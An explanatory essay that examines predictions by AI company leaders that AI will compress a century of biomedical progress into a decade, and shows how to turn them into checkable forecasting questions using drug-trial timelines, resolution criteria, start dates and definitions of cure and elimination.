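# Turning claims of a century of AI-driven biomedical progress into milestones that can be checked

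## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The "compressed 21st century" is the prediction that once AI reaches a certain level, the world will get 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. The phrase and the prediction come from Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work as a biologist. The essay lists what those years might bring, from the end of most cancer to a doubled human lifespan. Amodei concedes that he used no rigorous method to make the list and that its details will almost certainly prove wrong. Nobody can check "a century of progress" until someone breaks it into milestones. Each milestone has to be an event or a measured level with a deadline, so that an outsider can later judge whether it was reached.

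The 5 to 10 years run from the arrival of what Amodei calls powerful AI, not from the date of the essay. He defines powerful AI as a system that beats Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, uses a computer as a remote worker would, carries out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought this could arrive as early as 2026 but allowed that it could take much longer, so the prediction might fall due in the early 2030s or long after. Powerful AI has no body, but it can control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run. Much of the argument depends on this ability. Amodei is describing a "virtual biologist" that does the whole job, rather than software that analyzes data gathered by humans.

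### The argument for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei guesses that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or deliberately changing them. CRISPR lets a biologist edit a chosen gene. Genome sequencing reads an organism's DNA, and its cost has dropped by several orders of magnitude in a couple of decades. CAR-T therapy takes immune cells out of a patient and reprograms them to attack a cancer. Each tool makes many smaller projects possible, so Amodei thinks everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from such tools.

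Amodei thinks more intelligence would produce more such tools, partly because the same few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which looks more like skill than random search. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects were often scrappy afterthoughts, so lack of money does not seem to have been the obstacle. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so a large enough workforce could pursue many at once. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. Ten times the old pace gives the headline figures of 50 years of progress in 5 years and 100 in 10.

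The multiplication assumes that all progress speeds up tenfold. Suppose instead that the big discoveries account for exactly half of progress and that AI speeds up only those. Each calendar year then brings 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 years of progress, and the window yields about 27 to 55 years rather than 50 to 100. To get the full tenfold speedup, the other half has to follow quickly from the tools. In the past, this has tended to be slow. *Timelines of translational science* tracked biomedical technologies from their beginnings and found a median of 29 years to the first clinical trial and 36 years to the first approved drug. Better researchers could plausibly shorten much of the early wait, when people are still working out how to make a technique reliable. It would be harder to shorten the trials, which took a median of 8 years from first trial to approval for the drugs in that study.

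Amodei accepts that research has a minimum duration. Cells grow at their own pace, animal experiments can take months and human ones years, and some experiments cannot start until an earlier one has given its result. A million copies of an AI system can run a million experiments in parallel, but none can get a result before the cells have grown. This fixed delay can explain why Amodei's essay is very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, which is at least as fast on average. The delay can use up a whole year but only part of a decade. If it is real, results should cluster toward the end of the window, and milestones that all fall due in the second year would be missed even if Amodei were right.

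### How a drug reaches patients

Clinical trials are the part of this floor with the best records. Before any trial, researchers choose a target, usually a protein in the body whose activity affects a disease. They then find or design a molecule that acts on it and test that molecule in cells and animals. This preclinical work has no standard length. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* gives a median of 5.1 years from a company's first financing to its first human trial, but from only nine companies, and with a very wide spread. (Biologics are drugs made from living cells or their products, such as antibodies.)

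To begin human trials in the United States, a company files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, the application must contain animal data, manufacturing information, and detailed plans for the trials. The company then waits 30 days while the agency looks for unreasonable risks. Clearing this step shows that a drug is safe enough to try in people, but it is no evidence that the drug works.

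Human testing runs through three phases, which the FDA's *Step 3* describes by size, length and purpose. A company whose drug survives all three files a new drug application (NDA) or, for a biologic, a biologics license application (BLA). The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether to accept the filing for review. The FDA's *Step 4* puts the review of a complete application at 6 to 10 months. The table sets these official lengths beside two sets of industry figures: the time that successful drugs spent in each stage in 2011–2020, from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, and the share of programs that passed each stage in 2014–2023, from Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*

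| Stage | What it shows | Official length of one study or review | Time in the stage | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Tolerable doses and acute side effects, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | 2.3 years | 47.3% |
| Phase II | First evidence on benefit and more on safety, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 3.6 years | 28.0% |
| Phase III | Whether the drug helps a specific group of patients, in 300 to 3,000 people | 1 to 4 years | 3.3 years | 55.0% |
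| NDA or BLA | Whether the evidence justifies sale for a stated use | 6 to 10 months | 1.3 years | 91.8% |

The stages take longer than the studies inside them because companies must also recruit patients and because programs sit idle between trials. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* found that these idle intervals grew by three months in its latest figures.

Multiplying the pass rates together shows that 6.7% of programs that enter Phase I are eventually approved, or about one in 15. For cancer the figure is 4.7%, or one in 21. Chancellor counts each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate program, so these are not quite the odds per drug. Still, an AI-designed molecule announced as being in Phase I will most likely fail. The start of a Phase III trial is a much stronger sign of eventual approval. About half of the programs that reach this point are approved, on average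 four to five years later. This makes it a useful early indicator, meaning a milestone that people can observe years before the final outcome.

A drug can get FDA approval without curing a disease. Approval means that the FDA judged the drug safe and effective for a particular use, and as Amodei points out, the average cancer drug adds only a few months of survival.

Estimates of how long the whole clinical stretch takes vary. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade journal, gives IQVIA's figures as 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, so by this measure the process slowed in the most recent year. *Breast cancer drugs* reports median times from IND to first approval of 7.8 years for breast cancer drugs and 6.9 for other cancer drugs. If the process takes 10 years, a molecule that entered trials the day powerful AI arrived would reach patients just as Amodei's window closed. If it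 takes 7, only drugs that entered trials in the first three years would reach patients in time. At today's pace, then, most of what powerful AI invented would still be in testing when the claim was due to be judged.

Amodei replies that trials are large and slow today mainly because they have to detect the small or ambiguous effects of today's drugs. A drug that works very well can be tested in fewer patients and less time. His example is the COVID-19 vaccines. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, which used ten years of European registration data, found that the two fastest took eight months, against a median of 7.3 years for all the infectious-disease medicines it covered. Amodei thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work this well, with many in development at once.

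This argument works well for some diseases and poorly for others. The vaccine trials finished quickly in part because so many volunteers were catching the virus at the time. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to last until untreated participants fall ill, however well the drug works. Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer, make a similar distinction in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, published in August 2026. They argue that laboratory analysis can sometimes replace a patient trial for a near-copy of an existing biologic, but that an AI prediction, however strong, cannot replace one for an Alzheimer's mechanism that nobody has tested in humans. Amodei sees the same difficulty with drugs against aging and hopes that AI will supply better animal models or simulations. That would help, but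 it is another prediction and gives no reason to believe the first.

Regulators can also change these times, with or without AI. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that the default for approval would be one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence, which the law had allowed since 1997, instead of two trials (Gibson Dunn, *One and Done*). In September the agency began a pilot program to bring drugs into human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Under a voucher program from 2025, the FDA also aimed to review chosen drugs in one to two months. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the agency quietly stopped moving new applications forward after issuing 22 vouchers and approving about a dozen of the drugs, though the health department maintains that the pilot continues. Faster review can shorten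 only 1.3 of the 10.5 years in the table, but a milestone that counts approvals will reflect changes like these along with any effect of AI.

### The parts of a forecasting question

Forecasters have conventions for making predictions checkable. Metaculus, a website where volunteers assign probabilities to future events, wants each question written so that readers can agree, both before and after the event, on whether an outcome satisfies its terms. It compares a question's rules to a legal contract. Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?", and it suggests asking instead what score the country will get in a named report for a named year.

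A usable question has five parts. The event is what has to happen, or the quantity to be measured. The deadline is the last date that counts. The resolution criteria are the written rules for resolving the question to yes, no or a number. The data source is where one looks up the answer, which for many medical questions will be a published statistic, called the outcome measure. The resolver is the person, panel or procedure that applies the rules.

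Who resolves a question depends on the forecasting venue. On Metaculus, the site's administrators normally do, and they can void a question if its rules don't cover what happened. The site combines users' forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones, and it scores each forecaster. Manifold is a play-money prediction market. Users buy and sell shares in an outcome, the price serves as the probability, and whoever wrote the question usually resolves it. Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site run by a company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on skilled forecasters. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, at the American policy research organization RAND, collects crowd forecasts on questions of interest to policymakers. For an expert panel, an organizer selects specialists and asks them for probabilities, sometimes in several rounds.

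None of them could do much with this question:

> Will AI cure cancer by 2035?

Cancer is more than a hundred diseases, and by Amodei's account, CAR-T therapy has already largely cured some types of leukemia. A generous resolver might therefore answer yes once an AI-designed drug had largely cured one more type of cancer. A strict one could wait until every cancer, however rare, had been cured. "By 2035" might or might not include 2035 itself. The question also omits which country it covers, how much of the work AI must have done, where to look for the answer and who decides. Two forecasters who agreed completely about the future of medicine could therefore give probabilities of 95% and 1%.

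A sound version might read as follows:

> Will the age-adjusted U.S. cancer death rate be at least 50% lower in 2036 than in 2024? The question resolves using final mortality data from the National Center for Health Statistics, with both rates adjusted to the same standard population. It is void if the agency has not published a final 2036 rate by December 31, 2038. A panel of three cancer epidemiologists, named before forecasting opens, applies these rules.

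Age adjustment removes the effect of an aging population, which would otherwise push cancer deaths up even as treatment improved. The recent trend gives a reason for choosing 50% as the threshold. Amodei puts the recent fall in cancer death rates at about 2% a year. At that pace, the rate would drop by roughly a fifth over these 12 years and take about 34 years to halve. Halving it in 12 would therefore mean that medicine and public health had made about 34 years of ordinary progress in that time.

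The rewritten claim no longer mentions cures or AI. Deaths could halve through earlier detection or less smoking without a single new cure, and nobody can tell from a death rate who or what lowered it. To put AI back, the author would have to add an attribution clause (a rule saying how much of the work AI must have done) and find evidence that a resolver could use to apply it. The fixed date is also a problem, because if powerful AI arrived only in 2034, we would learn almost nothing about Amodei's prediction from a "no" in 2036. The author could instead count the years from the arrival of powerful AI, but then somebody would have to decide when it arrived.

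## Extracting a testable statement from the claim

Whether a question should run to a fixed date or count years from the arrival of powerful AI depends partly on what the speaker promised. So the first step is to take the speaker's exact words and look for five things in them:

1. The start condition: the event from which the time runs.
2. The deadline: how much time the speaker allows after that event.
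3. The quantity: what has to change, and by how much.
4. The scope: which diseases, which people and which countries.
5. The attribution: how much of the work AI has to do.

Speakers usually leave some of these out, so the question's author has to supply them. The author should record which ones were added, because otherwise a speaker can be judged wrong on a term they never proposed. For example, Amodei never proposed the 50% threshold in the sample cancer question above.

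Amodei's headline prediction does fairly well by this procedure. It has a start condition (powerful AI), a deadline (5 to 10 years) and a scope (biology and medicine). The attribution is loose, since he writes of "AI-enabled" biology and medicine, which leaves room for plenty of human work. The quantity is the problem because it is the progress human biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years without AI, which nobody will ever observe. Amodei suggests picturing it as what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring. One could count inventions, but someone would have to decide whether each was as big as CRISPR, so his list of targets is easier to work with.

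Amodei asks readers to imagine the whole list achieved "7-12 years from now", which he says would fit an aggressive AI timeline. Subtracting the 5 to 10 years puts the arrival of powerful AI two years after the essay, in October 2026, and the list then falls due between October 2031 and October 2036. This is the closest he comes to giving the list a calendar date. He treats inventing a cure and delivering it to everyone as separate problems, and guesses that "maybe 50%" of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in the 5 to 10 years. Requiring worldwide results for any item on the list would therefore demand more than he predicted.

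### The targets in the 2024 essay

The table covers the seven targets in Amodei's biology list and the five in his mental health list. The words in quotation marks are his.

| Target | Hedges | Number | What a resolver would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease: reliable prevention and treatment | "nearly all", "natural" | None | A list of diseases and a standard for "reliable" |
| Cancer: elimination of most of it | "most", "seem possible" | Deaths and new cases both down 95% or more | A country and a baseline year |
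| Genetic disease: very effective prevention, effective cures | "most", "likely", "may" | None | A rule on whether a method must be in wide use or only exist |
| Alzheimer's: prevention | "good chance", "eventually" | None | A share of cases prevented |
| Other ailments, such as diabetes, obesity, heart disease and autoimmune disease: improved treatment | "most" | None | A minimum improvement |
| Biological freedom: full control over weight, appearance, reproduction and more | "I suspect" | None | A definition of control |
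| Lifespan: doubling | "may be hard to know" | 150 years | A way to see the result in time |
| Mental illness, such as depression, schizophrenia and addiction: cure | "most", "probably" | None | A rule on whether lasting treatment counts as a cure |
| "Structural" conditions, such as psychopathy: some remedy | "more difficult, but not impossible" | None | A promised result |
| Mental illness: genetic prevention | "seems possible" | None | A rule on whether a method must be in wide use or only exist |
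| Everyday problems, such as anger or poor focus: solved | None in the heading | None | A measure of any kind |
| Ordinary human experience: much better | "can be" | None | A measure of any kind |

Only the cancer and lifespan targets include a number for a future outcome. The lifespan figure is based on life expectancy, which Amodei says rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, so another doubling would give 150. He admits in a footnote that people might not be able to tell within the 5 to 10 years whether lifespan had doubled. Cancer is therefore the only target that a resolver could come close to applying as written.

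Even the cancer target is hard to test, because of the words "seem possible." If cancer deaths fell by 70%, Amodei could fairly reply that he had predicted the elimination of "most" cancer and had only called 95% possible. He derives the target from the 2% annual decline in death rates. If that decline continued, death rates would be 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100, but a 95% reduction would take 148 years. Medicine could therefore deliver the headline's full century of progress against cancer and still miss the 95% target. A test of the headline should use thresholds of about 64% and 87%, with a separate question about 95%. New cases also need their own question, because the 2% trend describes deaths.

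For several of his hedges, Amodei describes what he expects to be left over: drug-resistant strains that evolve in hospitals, an assortment of rare and difficult cancers, and genetic diseases that affect a large fraction of the body's cells. Whoever writes the resolution criteria can include these exceptions before forecasting opens. Without such a list, someone could exempt any disease that survived the decade by classifying it afterward as one of the hard ones.

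Other targets mix up different outcomes. Amodei writes in a heading that most mental illness can probably be cured, but in the explanation he writes of diseases being "very effectively treated", and in his summary of vastly better treatments "or even" cures. A daily pill that keeps depression away only while someone takes it is a very effective treatment, but most people would not call it a cure. He also writes that better embryo screening will probably "make it possible" to prevent most genetic disease, which could be true even if few parents used the screening.

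Embryo screening also cannot have its full effect within the ten-year window. If every parent began using a perfect test on the day powerful AI arrived, the oldest children affected would be about nine at the end of the window. Schizophrenia usually appears in the late teens or later, so the number of patients would hardly have changed. A milestone for this target would have to measure the test's accuracy or use.

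Amodei writes that there is a good chance of eventually preventing Alzheimer's with fairly simple interventions, once scientists understand the disease. "Eventually" sets no deadline, but the prediction is part of a list that he says AI might complete in 5 to 10 years. I expect defenders and critics of the prediction to disagree about whether that deadline applies to Alzheimer's. "Improved treatment" is too easy to satisfy, since one better diabetes drug might be enough.

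Amodei is firmest about some of the outcomes that are hardest to measure. He writes that everyday psychological problems "will also be solved", but calls cures for schizophrenia only probable. Counting hedges is therefore a poor way to choose which claims to test.

### How the claim changed

Most people know the prediction from later, shorter versions by Amodei and the heads of competing companies. Checking each version against the same five terms shows what it adds or leaves out.

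Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made his claim at the White House on January 21, 2025, at the launch of a data-center venture called Stargate. When President Trump asked how AI would help against disease, Altman replied that as the technology progresses, "we will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate", including "this cancer and that one, and heart disease", according to Gizmodo's *Tech Billionaires Announce 'Project Stargate' With Trump, But Where's Elon?* This gives a rough quantity to test, since one could count the diseases cured each year and compare the count with the past. But Altman gave no deadline or start condition, so he could always say that the rise was still to come.

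Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was interviewed on the CBS program *60 Minutes* in April 2025. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* summarizes him as believing that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. His own words were more tentative. VentureBeat quotes him as saying "I think one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help. Pressed on ending all disease, he said it was "within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so", according to Fanatical Futurist's *Biotech and enhanced humans* (2025). Business Today's headline, *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025), omits the "one day", the "maybe" and the "or so". A resolver who worked from the headline would hold Hassabis to a world without disease by April 2035, but the interview supports only the weaker claim that ending disease may be within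 reach by about then.

Hassabis also told CBS that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level cognitive abilities, was five to ten years away. If ending disease requires such AI first, his two estimates leave zero to five years to end disease after it arrives. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff where he works on "solving" disease, had cancer drugs in preclinical tests and hoped to reach clinical trials by the end of the year.

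Amodei kept the essay's separate aims for some time. *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in his *60 Minutes* interview he still spoke of treating most cancers, preventing Alzheimer's and doubling lifespan. On August 15, 2026, he was more defensive on X. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as conceding that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises". He called the promise to cure cancer a cliché that most people find deceptive, and added that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer", which is a demanding test but has no date.

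Within two weeks, Amodei again gave a date. On August 28, The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reported a post in which he said AI could help cure most human diseases within the next five to ten years. That period starts from the date of the post, not from the arrival of powerful AI.

Amodei repeated the figure on September 23, while sharing the news that Anthropic's model Claude had taken part in discovering a new enzyme system. *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), from the Chinese portal 新浪网, reports that he said curing most diseases in that time sounded hard but might happen if AI could be applied at every stage of biomedical research and development. This condition differs from the essay's start condition, because powerful AI could exist for years before hospitals and drug companies used it at every stage. The headline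 of Mion (2026), *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, omits Amodei's condition.

The boldest version of the claim came on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic began marketing its shares ahead of its stock-market listing. In the company's video for investors, quoted in *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and said that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He added that humanity could have an age of miracles "if we do this right", but he did not attach that condition to the deadline.

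EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) sets the video beside the essay, and the differences are large:

- **Start condition.** The essay's clock starts when powerful AI arrives. In the video it starts at once.
- **Cancer.** Amodei had expected to eliminate most of it, with some rare forms surviving.
- **Alzheimer's.** He had predicted prevention, and warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. People who already have the disease could still be living with it in 2036.
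- **Heart disease.** He had promised only improved treatment, so this is the biggest jump of the four.
- **Mental illness.** He had thought that most of it could "probably" be cured, and was much less sure about conditions rooted in the structure of the brain.

The only hedge left in the sentence is "I think". The video gives a deadline of November 10, 2036, but Amodei did not say how rare a disease must be to count as a relic. In the essay, he hoped that today's children would grow up to hear of disease as we hear of "scurvy, smallpox, or bubonic plague". Smallpox is gone, but a few people still get scurvy and plague, so a fair reading might allow some cases to remain.

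A resolver might also look at the letter to investors that Anthropic's seven founders wrote for the same share sale. Constantin reports that they wrote that AI would speed up medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. The list doesn't include mental illness, and the passage has no deadline. Investors could read this cautious version on the same day they watched the bolder one in the video. I would test the claim as Amodei spoke it in the video, and note the letter beside it.

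Critics have not always answered the same claim either. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. That is close to the claim in the video, although "cure" is narrower than "relic", because a disease can also vanish when nobody new gets it. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed as "complete BS" the idea that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years. None of the statements above gives a figure of 90%. Leiden said Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 compounds, and that none had independently produced a working drug. That is evidence against the tools Vertex tried, but Amodei's essay is about a much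 more capable system.

Ramesh also reports that Anthropic, in an October 27 update, described most of its drug work as preclinical. If those drugs entered human trials at the start of 2027 and took the usual 7 to 10 years, regulators would approve the successful ones between 2034 and 2037. Patients would then have to take them for long enough to turn a common disease into a relic. The video's deadline therefore depends almost entirely on trials becoming much faster, or on treatments that other companies are already testing.

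At least one recent claim has an earlier deadline. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reports that in early November 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted significant strides in biology and health over the next 12 to 18 months. That puts the deadline in late 2027 or the first half of 2028, but "significant strides" is no easier to judge than a century of progress.

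These cases are a good reason to find the original remark before writing a question. Business Today's headline made a remark stronger, and EconoTimes's made one weaker by changing "relics of the past" to "less intractable". The author should quote the whole sentence from a recording or the speaker's own post, include its date and the question the speaker was answering, and use a translation or paraphrase only to help find the original.

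### Has the clock started?

None of the statements above is a claim that powerful AI has arrived. Amodei gives his view most directly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay about AI's dangers. He repeats his definition there and writes that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. He sees "a very strong chance" that it comes in the next few years.

Anyone can compare Amodei's definition of powerful AI with the systems of December 2026, but the result differs from part to part. One of his examples is proving unsolved mathematical theorems, which AI has now done many times. Another part is running millions of copies of the system, which he expected the size of computer clusters to allow by about 2027. The part about remote work is probably the hardest to satisfy, because the system must do all of it, including directing experiments, better than the most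 capable humans. Nobody has publicly shown a system that does this for all remote work, so on a strict reading, powerful AI has not arrived. A reader who gave more weight to the mathematics could reasonably disagree, because Amodei never says whether every part must be met or how to test for being "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most fields.

The answer can move the deadline by more than a decade:

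| When powerful AI arrives | Basis for the date | 5 years later | 10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | The aggressive timeline in Amodei's 2024 essay | October 2031 | October 2036 |
| 2027–2028 | "1–2 years" in his 2026 essay | 2032–2033 | 2037–2038 |
| 2030–2035 | Hassabis's April 2025 estimate for human-level AI | 2035–2040 | 2040–2045 |
| Never | Skeptics of powerful AI | No deadline | No deadline |

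Hassabis's dates are later than Amodei's, even though he was estimating when AI would reach human-level ability, which is a lower standard. If meeting Amodei's standard took even longer, the dates in the third row would move later. The prediction in the last row cannot fail, because the period it covers never begins.

The first row may help to explain the video. If Amodei believed in November 2026 that powerful AI was already here or only months away, "less than a decade" would be roughly the essay's window without the explanation. Both versions can come true even if powerful AI arrives as late as November 2031, but only if the medical progress then takes the minimum of five years. If it takes the full ten, powerful AI must have arrived by the day Anthropic released the video.

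People with a stake in the result also have reasons to favor particular start dates. A later start gives Amodei more time to be right. A company selling shares may prefer investors to think that powerful AI is close, and a critic who wants to say the prediction has failed will want the earliest start. So the start date should not be left for the participants to argue over at the end.

Even a careful reader can accidentally add a date to a claim. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has predicted a century of progress in a decade. A review of AI predictions on the forum LessWrong listed this prediction with the date 2035. A commenter asked where the date had come from, since as far as they could tell Forethought's decade began with transformative AI, not with the prediction's publication. The reviewer replied that the wording had been confusing. Forethought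 had asked readers to imagine the past century's developments squeezed into the decade after 1925, and then to imagine everything expected by 2125 happening in ten years. Counting those ten years from 2025 gives 2035, but Forethought never said when they would begin. The reviewer replaced the entry with a different Forethought prediction, about how much further companies could scale up their training runs, which had a rough date of "likely well within a decade from now".

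### Two ways to set the date

Replacing the prediction is not an option for someone who wants to test that particular one. The first alternative is a conditional question, which counts only if an agreed trigger occurs:

> A panel of five people, named before forecasting opens, votes each December on whether a system meeting Amodei's definition of powerful AI exists. If a majority votes yes by December 2031, will the age-adjusted U.S. cancer death rate be at least 87% lower ten years after the year of that vote than it was in that year? The question is void if no majority votes yes by then.

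This statement stays close to what Amodei claimed. It uses his start condition and his longer deadline, and the 87% is what the present trend would bring in a century. Being wrong about when powerful AI arrives would not count against him here, because that is a separate prediction.

Relying on a panel vote delays the answer and adds a second thing to argue about. If the panel voted yes in 2031, the answer would come in 2041 or later, once the statistics were published. If the panel never votes yes, none of the forecasts can be scored, so people who expect that outcome have little reason to think hard about the medical part. The panel may also recognize powerful AI a year or two late, which would extend the deadline. A benchmark score could replace the panel vote as the trigger, but a system might pass the benchmark long before it could run a biology program. An announcement by Anthropic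 would be an even simpler trigger, but it would let Amodei's company choose when the countdown for his claim starts.

A high probability would show that forecasters expect cancer deaths to collapse in a world with powerful AI, but not that they expect AI to be the cause, since medical research might also get far more funding in such a world.

The second alternative is a fixed calendar date, such as the end of 2036. Everyone knows when the question closes, nobody has to define powerful AI, and forecasts from different sites are easy to compare. But the resulting probability combines beliefs about when powerful AI will come with beliefs about what it will do for medicine.

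Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that powerful AI arrives early enough to matter, and a 35% chance of reaching the milestone if it does. Ben puts these chances at 30% and 85%. Both give the milestone a 5% chance without powerful AI. Ana's forecast is 0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 29%. Ben's is 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 29%. They give the same forecast on the fixed-date question even though they disagree about nearly everything Amodei argues. A "no" in 2036 would not show which of them was right.

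A separate question about the arrival of powerful AI would show how Ana and Ben differ. It would again need a definition and a panel, but a dispute over the arrival date would spoil only one of the two questions.

The choice between a fixed date and a conditional form should follow the claim's wording. A fixed date is right for the November 2026 video because Amodei set one himself, and the main task is to define "relics". The 2024 essay needs the conditional form, because holding it to 2036 would also test a guess that powerful AI arrived in 2026.

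## Measuring whether a disease has been cured or eliminated

Besides a start condition and a deadline, a question needs to specify which event counts, because "cure", "eliminate" and "relic of the past" can describe events decades apart. Pills that clear the hepatitis C virus from more than nine in ten patients came onto the U.S. market in 2013 and 2014, so a question about curing hepatitis C would have resolved yes more than a decade ago. A question about ending the disease would still be open, because the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about a million people a year still catch the virus. Polio still has no cure, but vaccination had stopped it from spreading in the United States by 1979, so a question about ending it there would have resolved yes while one about curing it would still be open.

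### Cured patients, approved cures and vanished diseases

A cured patient no longer has the disease, needs no more treatment and does not relapse. Doctors cannot wait forever to rule out a relapse, so they use a limited waiting period, which varies by disease. No single official definition of a cure covers all diseases. Doctors consider hepatitis C cured if the virus is still undetectable 12 weeks after the last pill. For many cancers, they customarily look for five years without a relapse, although some breast cancers return after ten or more.

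Epidemiologists can tell that some patients in a group have been cured without knowing which ones. They use relative survival, which *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the survival of cancer patients divided by the survival expected of similar people in the general population. Suppose relative survival drops to 60% over the first six years after diagnosis and then stays there. From that point the remaining patients die no faster than similar people in the general population, so treatment has in effect cured about 60% of the group.

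An approved cure is a treatment that a regulator has allowed onto the market and that cures a stated share of patients. This is the easiest milestone to time because approval has an exact date. But approval doesn't prove that a treatment is a cure, so the resolver has to check the trial results. Results that show a cure may come years after approval, because a regulator can approve a cancer drug based on remissions that have lasted only a few months. If later results do show a cure, the resolver can use the approval date as the milestone's date.

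For elimination and eradication there are official definitions, which specialists worked out at a 1997 workshop on infectious disease. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, sets them out as a scale:

- Control brings a disease down to a level that is acceptable locally.
- Elimination of a disease means no new cases in a defined area.
- Elimination of an infection means that nobody in the area catches the germ either.
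- Eradication is a permanent, worldwide fall to zero infections.
- Extinction means that the germ no longer exists, even in a laboratory.

Health workers must continue their efforts at the first three levels and can stop only after eradication. The difference between a disease and an infection matters for diseases such as newborn tetanus. The bacterium that causes it lives in soil, so vaccinating mothers can end the disease in a country without getting rid of the bacterium.

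Dowdle writes that control and elimination have the same meanings for noninfectious diseases as for infectious ones. By those definitions, Amodei's "elimination of most cancer" would count as control, because cutting 2024's US cancer deaths by 95% would still leave about 31,000 a year.

Even a target of zero cases has to define which cases count. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to use elimination and eradication correctly in infectious disease reporting* (2025) lists malaria among the diseases eliminated from the United States, although American doctors still treat roughly 2,000 cases a year. Nearly all of those patients caught it abroad, and elimination is usually judged by local transmission alone. The same guide gives the WHO's rule for eradication, which is three years without continuous transmission anywhere in the world. Smallpox is the only human disease to have met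 this standard. Under this rule, a ten-year question about eradication that closed at the end of 2036 would require transmission to stop by the end of 2033.

Specialists define these words differently. A working group whose conclusions appear on the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) proposed dropping "elimination" and using "eradication" for the absence of a germ from a defined area. Under that definition a single country can eradicate polio, whereas Dowdle's requires eradication worldwide. The group also considered the phrase "elimination as a public health problem" imprecise. The Carter Center, a charity that works on neglected diseases, describes this standard as an arbitrary level of control and gives the example of leprosy below one case per 10,000 people. In a country with the population of the United States, that would permit about 34,000 new cases a year.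 A forecasting question can use an arbitrary level as long as the resolution criteria state the number. Such a level may also be the best reading of "relics of the past".

### The cancer target in numbers

If a death rate falls by a fraction r every year, the share remaining after n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. At Amodei's 2% a year, a fall of 95% would take 148 years. To fall that far in ten years, the rate would have to drop by about 26% every year, or by about 45% to do it in five. Speeding up the 2% trend tenfold gives only 18% a year.

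The death rate will probably fall more slowly in the early years. If the new treatments spend seven years in trials while the rate keeps falling by 1.5% a year, it would have to fall by about 62% a year in the remaining three to meet the ten-year target.

Amodei's 2% a year is also a little high. Siegel and colleagues report that the U.S. cancer death rate fell by 1.5% a year from 2001 to 2023 (1.8% for men and 1.3% for women). The National Cancer Institute's *Overall Cancer Statistics* gives slightly smaller annual declines of 1.6% for males and 1.1% for females. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest final figure, 139.4 cancer deaths per 100,000 people in 2024, which is 1.7% lower than in 2023.

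The difference between annual declines of 1.5% and 2% compounds over a century. At 1.5%, the death rate falls by 53% in 50 years and 78% in 100, and takes about 198 years to fall by 95%. The 87% threshold in the conditional question above would therefore represent about 135 years of progress rather than 100. Someone testing Amodei's argument on its own terms could keep his 2%, but the measured 1.5% is a better estimate of what human biologists would have achieved without AI.

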